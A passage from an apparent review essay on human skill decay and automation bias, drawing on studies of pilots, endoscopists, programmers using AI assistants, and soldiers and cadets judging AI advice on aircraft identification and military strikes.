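| Hidden failure | Pilots who said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Left the assigned path or neared a stall | Diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter that lagged | 16 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Heading indicator that was skewed | 15 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| False airspeed on every display | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

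Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was odd, but many did not check another instrument. All five pilots who ignored the other altimeters left their assigned altitude. When the airspeed reading failed, 14 pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning, but only five added power, and half the group set off the warning at least four times. A drone operator could similarly remark that a "truck" looks strange and still approve it without opening a second image.

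### Why steering held up better

Casner and colleagues build on a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. Their hand-eye skills had held up well, but their memory for procedures and ability to keep track of the flight had deteriorated. One explanation is that people don't easily forget skills that have become automatic, such as steering. Cognitive skills need regular use, however well someone first learned them.

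Pilots monitoring a navigation computer are supposed to check its calculations and follow its progress on a chart, which should keep their skills in use. To find out whether they did, an experimenter stopped roughly every two minutes to ask the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20 percent of the time when the computer navigated, compared with 5 percent when they navigated themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56), but with only 16 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.1 and 0.8. The correlation also doesn't show whether mind-wandering led to the errors, since a pilot who navigates badly may find less to think about while the computer navigates.

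Recent practice may explain why these pilots' manual skills held up better than their cognitive ones. Eleven of them sometimes flew by hand, but none ever navigated by beacons alone. The tasks also differed in how quickly pilots could notice a mistake. A pilot who steers badly sees a needle move within seconds, whereas one who forgets to set a heading may notice only after flying the wrong way.

Casner and colleagues tested each pilot once and had no earlier scores, so they could show that the pilots were weak at these tasks but could not measure how much the pilots' skills had declined. Some pilots may never have been good at diagnosing a blocked airspeed sensor. Pilots who said they sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others, perhaps because airlines rehearse only a few familiar faults.

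### When steering fades too

In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) found that recent practice predicted the accuracy of pilots' manual flying better than total flight hours or years since flight school. A European airline picked the 126 pilots at random, so confident pilots could not skew the sample by volunteering. In the simulator, the autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before touchdown, in gusty wind with cloud down to 270 feet. Short-haul pilots, who had made about 16 landings in the previous month, kept closer to the ideal path than long-haul pilots, who had made two to four.

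The long-haul pilots also flew a different aircraft, the Airbus A340, which is more than four times as heavy as the short-haul A320. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, but Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, accept that aircraft type could explain part of the difference. They re-examined the same flights and found that short-haul pilots were more likely to keep correcting small errors in height, while more of the long-haul pilots left a small error uncorrected. Some of the lost precision may therefore reflect a choice to save effort, which a pilot could reverse when necessary.

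The two research groups also measured flying accuracy differently. Haslbeck and Hoermann recorded every small departure from the ideal path, while Casner and colleagues counted only large ones, so a pilot could fly less precisely by the first measure and still make no error by the second. Haslbeck and Hoermann did not test navigation or fault diagnosis, so their results do not rule out a faster decline in those skills.

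But the loss of skill was not always harmless. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014), in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers, most of whom probably also belonged to the group of 126. Seven captains and two first officers exceeded the deviation that a licensing test allows. That difference could be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.07), but the captains' typical deviation was more than twice as large, and chance is very unlikely to explain that.

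Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, avoided differences between aircraft by testing 66 pilots who all flew the Boeing 737 for one airline. They had to fly an approach in cloud with one engine shut down and no automatic help, then abandon the landing. Examiners rated 22 percent of them tolerable but notably weak. Total flight hours did not correlate with any measure of performance. Pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the past month held their airspeed more steadily (a correlation of 0.44), and poor airspeed control is a common factor in accidents involving manual flying.

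Ebbatson calculated dozens of correlations, some of which would look significant by chance, but the one with airspeed was among the strongest. A larger problem is that pilots partly decide how often to fly by hand, and those who are already good at it may choose to do it more. An airline could find out whether practice improves skill by assigning some pilots extra practice at random and testing everyone before and after.

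Ebbatson's work also suggests that manual flying depends partly on cognitive skill. The expert pilots he interviewed said they fly by predicting what the aircraft will do next, so they need only a few small corrections. He suspects that pilots who are out of practice have to concentrate so hard on each correction that they stop monitoring the airspeed. If so, part of the manual skill that fades is the ability to think ahead of the aircraft.

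An air force that wants its drone operators to be able to take over by hand would have to record how recently each of them has flown manually, and should not rely on their own assessment of their skill. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, reports that 30 airline pilots flew basic instrument manoeuvres below the standard required for their licence, although they rated their own skill highly. Operators may not seek out practice either. According to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), a trade-press report, airline pilots avoid flying by hand because they fear setting off alerts in the systems that record their flights.

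### How fast skills decay

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles on people who had stopped using a skill altogether. It expressed the loss as d, the change in average performance divided by the standard deviation. Immediately after training, d was −0.01, or almost no change. After more than a year without practice, it was −1.4. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person would then do worse than about 92 percent of people fresh from training.

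People lost less skill at physical tasks than at cognitive ones, as in the cockpit experiments. Some psychologists had expected cognitive skills to last longer, because people can rehearse a mental task in their heads while they are away from it. Arthur and colleagues excluded studies that involved such rehearsal, so their result applies to people who give the task no thought in the meantime. A supervisor who worked through each of the computer's decisions might keep more of the skill. About 88 percent of the data came from laboratory studies, often of artificial tasks, which people forget faster than tasks they care about.

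A much larger analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), drew on 457 reports about skills that involve movement. Without practice, people lost half their gain in accuracy after about six and a half months and half their gain in speed after about 13 months. An operator who returns from half a year of other duties could therefore still work fast but make more mistakes, and a supervisor who judged her by speed would miss the problem. It is unknown whether accuracy also fades first in judging targets, since that work involves hardly any skilled movement.

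Different parts of a target review may fade at different rates. Arthur and colleagues found that people retained more when a test let them recognise the right answer than when they had to recall it. Judging whether an outlined shape is a truck is mostly recognition. Remembering unprompted to ask whether a former barracks now houses refugees is recall, so it is more likely to be forgotten. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* reports that people also forget fixed sequences of steps faster than continuous tasks, and links greater mental demands to greater loss. An on-screen checklist would help the operator follow the sequence, but not answer the questions on it.

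People lose a skill more slowly if they keep training after they first get it right. Arthur and colleagues cite a 1982 experiment in which people learned to take apart and reassemble an M60 machine gun, and those who trained well past their first success forgot less. The military could apply this to target review by continuing to train recruits after they first pass the test, if it can find the instructors and the time.

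### Doctors who worked with a detection aid

The closest parallel to an operator whose software outlines vehicles may be a doctor whose software outlines growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, 2025) reports on experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had begun to use such software. After it was introduced, doctors used it for some examinations but not for others. The researchers looked only at examinations done without the software, and compared those from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after.

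Before, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. Afterwards, the figure was 22.4 percent of 648 patients. The 95 percent confidence interval for this drop of six percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

The study has no comparison group of doctors who never received the software, so anything else that changed at the same time could have lowered the detection rate. Later patients may have had fewer growths to find. The clinics also carried out many more examinations in the second period, and tired or hurried doctors find fewer growths. To separate these causes, researchers would have to introduce the software at randomly chosen clinics and track unaided detection both there and at the clinics without it.

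If the software did cause the fall, the doctors may have begun to search less actively because they had grown used to a box appearing around anything suspicious. "Deskilling" may be the wrong word for that. Each doctor had performed thousands of examinations and still worked unaided on some days, so three months seems too short for them to forget what an adenoma looks like. Losing the habit of searching would harm patients just as much, but the doctor may need only regular unaided sessions and a report on what he missed, whereas a doctor who no longer recognises a growth needs retraining.

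A targeting operator who had lost the same habit would be more likely to overlook a minibus that her software had not outlined, however well she judged the trucks.

### Learning less in the first place

The doctors and pilots had all learned to work unaided before they worked with automation. A beginner who has the software from the first day has no unaided skill to lose, but may never acquire it. The two problems look the same on a test with the software switched off. Researchers must measure the same people before and after they work with automation to show that skill was lost, and must compare beginners who train with the software to those who train without it to show that skill was never learned.

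Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, made the second comparison in research for the AI company Anthropic. They asked 52 software developers to complete programming tasks with a code library new to them, and gave a randomly chosen half an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI help. Those who had used the assistant scored 50 percent on average, and the others scored 67 percent. The assistant did not make people significantly faster at the tasks.

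Because the assistant was assigned at random, this is better evidence of cause than the study of the Polish clinics. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person needs most when checking a machine's work. Developers without the assistant ran into more errors of their own and had to resolve them, which may be how they learned.

How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Those who asked it to explain ideas did much better on the quiz than those who had it write the code. But Shen and Tamkin did not assign people to these habits, so those who asked for explanations may have scored better because they were more capable or more curious. The experiment was also short, with the quiz straight after the tasks. It cannot show whether the AI users would have caught up after a month of work, or would ever have needed the missing knowledge in a job where the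 assistant is always available.

### An operator who has never chosen a target unaided

A recruit who trains only on software that proposes targets is in the same position as those developers. A refresher course designed for veterans would not help her, because she never learned the skills it reviews. The reassuring result from the 747 simulator does not apply to her either. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings assume pilots mastered the skills at the start, and that less thorough initial training could invalidate them.

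It is less obvious that operators in the loop need to be able to choose targets without software. If the software fails, they can usually decline to attack, whereas an airline pilot whose computers fail must still land. Defence against incoming rockets is an exception, because doing nothing can also lead to deaths. In most other cases, the main reason to teach operators to choose targets unaided is that it may help them notice when the software is wrong.

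Experiments give conflicting evidence on whether unaided practice helps people who later use automation. Shen and Tamkin's results suggest that beginners learn to find errors by struggling without help. Yet in the drone-search experiment by Cummings, Huang and colleagues, novices who had first practised the work that automation later took over misclassified more targets when they used the automated search. Shen and Tamkin tested programmers without AI, whereas the drone operators used the software during their test. Unaided practice might therefore build knowledge that people still don't use when a recommendation is on the screen.

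An armed force could test which kind of training better teaches people to catch errors by dividing recruits at random into two groups. One group would learn to find and identify vehicles in raw video before seeing any recommendations from the software. The other would spend the same hours using the software, with false labels mixed in and the right answer shown after each decision. Both groups would then review the same set of valid and wrong targets, and take the test again six months later to show how much of the ability lasts.

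Until someone runs such a trial, good results from a service's present operators are weak evidence of how their successors will perform. Many of today's reviewers may have learned to read imagery before software did it for them, just as the plant monitors in Bainbridge's day had once run their plants by hand. If a service pools the scores of veterans and recruits, the average could stay high for years while each new intake does worse than the last.

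## Laboratory experiments on complacency and automation bias

An operator can keep all her skill and still not use it once software has given her an answer. Psychologists have studied this problem since the early 1990s, mostly with students at simulated control panels. The researchers decide when the automation fails, so they can count how many people notice.

### Failures that people overlook

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave people without pilot training three jobs at once on a simple flight simulator. Participants steered with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and dealt with faults. The system occasionally missed a fault, and the participant was supposed to step in.

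For some people the system caught the same proportion of faults throughout, while for others it alternated between good and poor performance. People with the steady system noticed about 33 percent of its failures, compared with about 82 percent for people with the changeable one. A system that performs steadily gives the person watching it little reason to check it, even if it still misses some faults.

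When people only had to watch the gauges, they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the system was. They evidently knew what a failure looked like. When they had three jobs, they attended to the two that needed their hands. Steering was therefore part of what distracted them, as it was for the pilot in Williams's experiment who missed an approaching aircraft. Software that flies the drone removes that distraction, though a commander may fill the operator's free time with a second drone or a radio.

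### The same events with and without an aid

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students that she, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999. The students used a joystick to keep a circle on a moving target. They also had to press the right button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 of these events. Half the students had an aid that announced the events and told them which button to press. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Skitka had told the students that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges never were.

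| | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events that the aid handled properly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Noticed, of the six events that the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Correct, of the six events with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 (no instruction given) |
| Total out of 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students with the aid missed 41 percent of the events it did not announce, compared with 3 percent for the students without it, and obeyed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions. They still did better overall, because they gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and lost about six on the other twelve. If a mistake on one of those twelve did twice as much harm as a mistake on an ordinary event, the aid would have done more harm than good. Such a difference is quite possible in an attack, where obeying a wrong instruction may kill the people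 in a minibus, while a slow response may only let a truck drive away.

The aid alone handled 88 of 100 events correctly. The students caught between five and six of its twelve errors but got wrong five events that it had handled correctly, so adding a person improved the total by less than one event. This count favors the students, because Skitka treated any response to an unannounced event as noticing it, even a press of the wrong button.

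The students underestimated the aid, thinking it announced 81 percent of events when it announced 94 percent. But those who said it let them off-load responsibility tended to make more errors of both kinds. A person can evidently doubt a machine and still leave the checking to it, particularly when checking means looking away from a moving target. The students were earning course credit and nothing depended on their answers, so we can infer little about a military headquarters from the error rates themselves.

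### Aids that inform and aids that recommend

Situation awareness means knowing what is going on, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, measured it while people chose routes for a car with the help of an expert system. In some versions the system only advised, and in the most automated one it decided alone. When the system broke down, people who had left the decisions to it understood the situation less well and took longer to decide for themselves, although they had not found the work significantly easier beforehand. Endsley and Kiris attributed this to the change from actively working out a choice to passively watching the system make one. The task was to choose a route, so it involved no loss of steering skill.

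Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) studied targeting decisions in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*. Eighteen participants identified the most dangerous enemy unit on a screen and chose a friendly unit to attack it. One aid organised the relevant information, while three others recommended what to do. When correct, all four aids sped up participants' decisions. In the condition with more reliable aids, wrong recommendations reduced accuracy more than wrong information did. In the less reliable condition, both reduced accuracy.

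Rovira and colleagues advise designers who can't guarantee perfect recommendations to support users' own analysis or let them inspect the raw data. The advice is sensible, but informing and recommending are harder to separate on a real targeting screen. A red outline labeled "truck" counts as information, but it already contains the judgment that matters most. An operator could reject every recommended attack and still be misled by the outlines.

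Leaving the final act to a person may keep them more alert. In one condition of *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified the target, and the pilot decided when to release the weapon. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task in this condition than under full automation. The researchers conclude that pilots should keep control of weapon release. The result supports doing so to keep pilots attentive, but faster responses do not show that a pilot would have noticed a wrongly identified target.

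### Why attention drifts, and whether experts are immune

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and explained both problems in terms of attention. A person with several tasks gives less attention to the one a machine is doing, because the others will suffer at once if she neglects them. Usually nothing goes wrong, so she grows more confident that she can look less often, and by the time the machine errs she may not be looking at all. The same process affects her decisions, because she consults less of the evidence behind a recommendation or looks at it without taking it in.

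Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots of computerised airliners fly simulated routes on which the automation sometimes misled them. When the pilots later explained their decisions, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared. A targeting operator might likewise sincerely report seeing a gun barrel on a vehicle that had none. An investigator would learn more from a record of which images she opened and for how long than from her account.

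Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" because they think it hides the variety of reasons people miss what a computer misses. An operator with 30 requests an hour cannot study every one, and she may be right to spend most of her time on the doubtful ones. She will then miss some errors without being careless. A researcher can call her complacent only after establishing how much checking the software's error rate warranted, which few experiments do. If she missed errors because she had too many requests, retraining her would do less good than sending her fewer.

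Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not remove them. Their account suggests that this is because people who practice with software that is usually right repeatedly find that their checks were unnecessary. Thousands of flight hours may therefore not protect an operator from accepting a wrong label.

But experts can be vulnerable to automation bias and still do better than novices. When Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists wrong suggestions about mammograms, accuracy fell at every level of experience, though less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow the suggestions. The veterans in the drone-search experiment by Cummings, Huang and colleagues also made fewer classification errors when the program was wrong. A radiologist's advantage comes from knowing what a tumour looks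 like, so the corresponding expert in targeting is someone who has looked at many vehicles from above, whether or not that person can fly an aircraft.

### Whether more automation means a worse failure

Much of this evidence seems to fit what Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder (*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, 2020). The more a system automates, the better people perform and the less work they have while it functions, but the worse they perform when it fails. Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis, by three of them and a colleague, of 18 experiments.

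For each experiment, the meta-analysis ranked the versions of a system twice, once by how much they automated and once by how well people performed with them. It then measured how closely the two rankings agreed using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when they match perfectly and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
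| Performance after it broke down and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Tau measures how consistently a result goes in one direction, and a consistent effect can still be small. For takeovers, the trade-off looked most severe in experiments comparing software that only analyses information with software that also chooses an action, where the average tau was −0.90. But only two of those experiments measured takeovers, and the same three researchers ran both.

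Taking over from the software also matters less for someone who approves targets and can usually decline to attack. The greater danger for her is software that keeps running but is wrong. The meta-analysis counted failure to notice such errors as a sign of poor situation awareness. With more automation, awareness fell in five experiments, was unaffected in four and rose in two. Nearly all the participants in the 18 experiments were students or other novices.

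Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the effect among professionals. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator, using a computerised procedure system that did varying amounts of the work. The crews' situation awareness rose as the system did more, but the expected changes in workload and in how well they handled failures did not appear.

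Wickens and colleagues replied that a valve in the plant had failed but the procedure system never had, and that a working aid might well help a crew deal with a broken valve. They also objected that the experiment measured awareness by asking crews which readings were important at a given moment. A crew member can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The experiment did not measure routine performance for comparison with performance in a failure, and with eight crews in each condition it could have missed a real effect. The crews' own ratings did suggest that they felt further out of the loop with more automation.

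In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and kept their conclusion that designers of complex systems have little evidence for the trade-off. They have since proposed a classification of the ways automation can fail, so that experimenters can be clearer about which one they are testing.

The objection about the valve is the strongest one for targeting. The nuclear crews were like a drone operator whose aircraft loses its engine while the software labels every vehicle correctly. Their results suggest that she could cope with the engine failure, but are not evidence of how she would handle a wrong label. Jamieson and Skraaning are right, though, that experiments on students are a weak basis for predicting what professionals will do. In an earlier exchange, they had argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so performance in one can't be deduced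 from data on the other. If that is true, a nuclear control room is no better a guide to a targeting cell than a student's joystick task, and an armed force would have to test its own crews on its own software.

The evidence on ordinary drivers who monitor partly automated cars is also divided. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, report that some earlier studies found a marked increase in glances away from the road when the automation was on. Some found that it put drivers' mental workload at an unsuitable level, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. In one 40-minute simulated drive, people who monitored the automation detected fewer hazards as time went on and reported high workload and stress. Monitoring can therefore be tiring in itself, and a drone operator may become mentally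 tired even without steering by hand.

### Warnings, second opinions and accountability

Letting people experience failures during training is among the more promising remedies. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people ran a simulated plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had encountered wrong diagnoses in training later checked more of the evidence before accepting the aid's advice, though still not everything they should have. The result supports including false labels when training people to review targets.

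Teaching people about automation bias also helps, but they still follow many wrong instructions. In a second experiment, Skitka tested 144 students, some alone and some in pairs. One group was told it could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and another was told it had to. A third group was taught about automation bias, the two errors it causes and how to avoid them. The groups obeyed an average of 3.8, 3.3 and 2.6 of the six wrong instructions. Only the lesson on automation bias made a statistically significant difference.

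Adding the word "Verify" to every on-screen instruction had no effect. Adding a second crew member, who was supposed to help with the monitoring but also had arithmetic problems to solve, had no effect either. Two officers who must both approve an attack could fail in the same way if both are busy and looking at the same outline.

None of these measures reduced how many unannounced events the students missed. People can check a wrong instruction, but they get no prompt to look for an event that the aid overlooks. Training operators to question labels may therefore not help them notice a minibus that has no label. They would also need a habit of searching the rest of the image, and commanders would have to give them time to do it.

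Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that students made fewer errors when they were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect of such demands on professional pilots, perhaps because pilots already expect to answer for their flying. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but this doesn't show that the feeling caused the difference, since careful pilots may be more likely to report it. Making an operator legally responsible for a strike may therefore not make her check more closely.

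The best evidence on display design comes from Rovira and colleagues' comparison of informing with recommending. The meta-analysis of 18 experiments found no sign that clearer displays reduced the effects of automation failures, but it had too few experiments to rule this out. A designer could take the idea behind Rovira's advice further and hide the software's label until the operator has entered her own, so that she would have to form a judgment without copying the software's. This would take extra time on every target, including the many that the software had labelled correctly.

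### A turn without the automation

*Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested whether people monitor a machine better after briefly doing its job. Participants steered and managed fuel for three half-hour sessions while an automated system looked after the engine gauges. In the middle of the second session, some took over the gauges for ten minutes. Until then, every group had detected few of the system's failures. After the automation resumed, the participants who had taken over detected significantly more failures than the others.

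The "manual" work that helped consisted of watching gauges and responding to faults, the same task participants would later supervise. Everyone in the experiment had been steering with a joystick throughout and still missed failures, so the result doesn't show that manual experience in general helps. For an operator who approves targets, the equivalent would be ten minutes of finding vehicles in raw video with the software switched off, rather than ten minutes of flying, which corresponds to the joystick work.

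The improvement also doesn't show that people became more skilled, since they had all learned the gauge task beforehand and ten minutes is little time to get much better at it. The turn probably drew their attention back to a part of the screen they had stopped watching. It may also have reminded them what a fault looked like, or just interrupted a dull routine. None of these explanations requires transfer of training.

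An experiment could separate the effect of manual practice from the effect of a break. Halfway through a shift, researchers would randomly assign target reviewers to spend ten minutes identifying vehicles unaided, flying a simulated drone by hand, resting, or continuing their usual work. All of them would then review the same mixture of valid and false targets. If those who flew the drone improved no more than those who rested, the break would explain their gain.

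## Experiments with AI advice on targets and the use of force

An operator who accepts a wrong target may kill someone, so the stakes are higher than in experiments where students watch for faults on simulated engine gauges. Several teams have therefore studied how people use software's advice about aircraft and air strikes. Some found that people followed the advice too readily, and others found that people distrusted it. The researchers measured different things, so these results conflict less than they seem to.

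### Friend or enemy

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's. The clues were the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person had ten test rounds, with seven or ten seconds to answer and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, they then received advice from "an AI algorithm" or "a human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing.

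A random draw decided whether the advice was right, so it was right about half the time, no matter how well tested the adviser was said to be. Because there were only two possible answers, the advice was no more accurate than random guessing.

People changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the rate depended on how much they knew about the technology. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one score. Their model predicts that people with the lowest score would switch 20 percent of the time, people in the middle 25 percent, and people with the highest score 16 percent. They interpret this as aversion among people who know nothing about AI, overconfidence among those who know a little, and appropriate reliance among those who know a lot.

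The switching rates alone do not support that interpretation. The people with the most knowledge switched least, so by this measure they look more averse than the beginners. Whether their reliance was appropriate depends on whether they switched to right or wrong answers, which the main analysis combines but an appendix separates. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake, rather than creating one, rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased. This is better evidence that knowledge of AI helps, though it covers only part of the sample. The statistical model also explains very little of the variation in who switched.

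Other factors had similar or smaller effects. People who got every practice aircraft right switched after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for those who got none right. Harder rounds raised switching after AI advice by 3.5 percentage points, and the claim of extensive testing raised it by 1.7 points.

Most participants were poor at the task. They identified an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, when guessing would have produced 2.5. Random advice doesn't make someone who is already guessing less accurate. It does harm only when a person could have answered correctly alone, as a trained operator looking at a clear image could.

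Holbrook and colleagues (2024) found a stronger effect of random advice. The civilians in their experiments formed their own judgments before receiving the advice, but still often reversed correct ones. Because the advice contained no information about the target, each of those reversals was a clear case of automation bias.

### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the aircraft experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

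Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias by counting how often people abandoned their own answer for the AI's wrong one. They used only the easier rounds, in which a person could check the aircraft against a guide. In rounds with wrong AI advice, the rate estimated from their model was 8.3 percent for cadets (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 percent for the public (15.0 to 21.3). They also give lower figures, 3.9 and 9.0 percent, but these appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right.

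The cadets were therefore less than half as likely to follow wrong advice. This is the most direct evidence so far that people in military training can resist a wrong recommendation about a target. It rests on few errors, since the cadets followed wrong advice only 20 times.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and civilians were equally prone to algorithm aversion, at 44.4 and 45.1 percent. These figures are hard to accept as a measure of aversion. The cadets had 516 of the easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice should have been right in about 258 of them. Yet the paper counts 229 rejections of right advice, which would mean that cadets refused it nearly nine times in ten. The cadets had identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, so they must often have agreed with right advice from the start. The count probably includes many of these rounds, in which a cadet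 had no reason to switch.

If so, we don't know whether the cadets were any better than the public at accepting good advice. They may have been good at telling right advice from wrong, or they may have been more reluctant to change their minds. They did switch less often, in 14 percent of the rounds with advice compared with 23 percent for the public. A reviewer who never changes her answer avoids following wrong recommendations but also gets no benefit from the software.

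The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to switch when the adviser was described as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues regard this as justified confidence, which West Point tries to teach. The habit is sensible if tested software is more accurate, but in this experiment the description had no connection with accuracy. An officer with the same habit depends on the honesty of whoever describes the software to her.

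### Israeli soldiers and proposed strikes

*Black Box Warfare*, published online by the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* on 2 July 2026, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers built a close replica of a decision-support system used in targeting. According to the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, they planned to have participants assess intelligence about targets from either AI or human analysts, and to see whether participants deferred more to the AI.

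In research by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI, especially when the expected harm to civilians was high. More detailed information eliminated the difference. Shereshevsky, a legal scholar, summarises the research in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). He reports no evidence of automation bias and complains that legal scholars often assume it without testing for it. His summary gives the direction of these differences but not their size.

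Unlike those in the aircraft task, the participants in these experiments belonged to an armed force and had to decide whether to approve a strike, which is much closer to what an operator in the loop does. The results give good reason to doubt that soldiers will approve whatever software proposes.

But comparing software with human analysts cannot show that people reject bad advice. Suppose that officers approve 95 of 100 wrong proposals from analysts and 90 of 100 equally wrong proposals from software. A researcher who compared the two rates would report algorithm aversion, because the officers trusted the software less than the analysts, even though they approved most of its wrong proposals. To detect automation bias, researchers have to include proposals that they know are wrong and that a careful person could recognise as wrong. The published abstract and Shereshevsky's summary report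 differences in approval but do not give the number of mistaken approvals.

It is equally uncertain whether the participants' caution was a mistake. Suppose an officer believes that analysts are right 85 percent of the time and software 80 percent. She may accept proposals from either when few civilians are nearby, but insist on 82 percent accuracy when a strike could kill a family, and so accept only the analysts' proposal. Her approvals would then differ most where expected harm is high, as the Israeli soldiers' did, even if she had no prejudice against machines. Whether she is wrong about the software depends on its actual accuracy.

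Even real aversion might not reduce the number of attacks. Shereshevsky imagines human analysts who find 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI system that produces 50 a day. If officers approved 90 percent of the analysts' targets and only half of the software's, they would approve 90 a year from the analysts and about 9,000 from the software.

### Explanations that reassure and explanations that help

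*Black Box Warfare* reports that features of "explainable AI", software that gives people some account of how it reached a result, reduced aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation of the recommendations (abstract reproduced in Schneier, 2026, *AI for Military Support*). According to a reader's summary beneath Schneier's post, the second experiment added three pieces of source data to each proposed strike.

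Less aversion is an improvement only if people still reject wrong proposals. In terms of signal detection theory, an explanation can make a reviewer better at telling valid targets from wrong ones, or it can make her more willing to approve any target. Either change raises the number of approvals. The table shows an invented case with 900 valid and 100 wrong proposals, in which both kinds of explanation halve the number of valid targets that reviewers reject.

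| | No explanation | Explanation that only reassures | Explanation that helps people judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid targets approved | 540 | 720 | 720 |
| Valid targets rejected | 360 | 180 | 180 |
| Wrong targets approved | 30 | 53 | 30 |
| Share of approvals that are wrong | 5% | 7% | 4% |

In the middle column, reviewers have the same sensitivity as before (a d′ of about 0.8) but approve more. A researcher who measured only the gap between software and human analysts could not tell that column from the last one. The gap could also close because people had become more doubtful about the analysts.

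Three pieces of source data could help a reviewer if one of them contradicted the recommendation. For a proposed strike on a house, a phone location, a photograph and a witness report might show that the wanted man had left a week earlier. If the software showed only evidence that supported its own proposal, the same display would mostly reassure her. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review to support designs that prompt people to verify the output independently, and warn that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. A rise in soldiers' confidence therefore proves very little, and an armed force buying such software should ask for results from tests that included false targets.

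### What each experiment measured

| Experiment | People | Decision | Advice | Did it measure rejection of bad advice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults in nine countries | Is the aircraft friendly or hostile? | Right about half the time | Only in an appendix; the main result combines good and bad advice |
| Holbrook and colleagues | Civilians | Judgments about using force | Random | Yes, through reversals of correct judgments |
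| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 civilians | Is the aircraft friendly or hostile? | Right about half the time | Yes, in the easier rounds |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Should the strike go ahead? | From software or human analysts | Its abstract reports no such measure |

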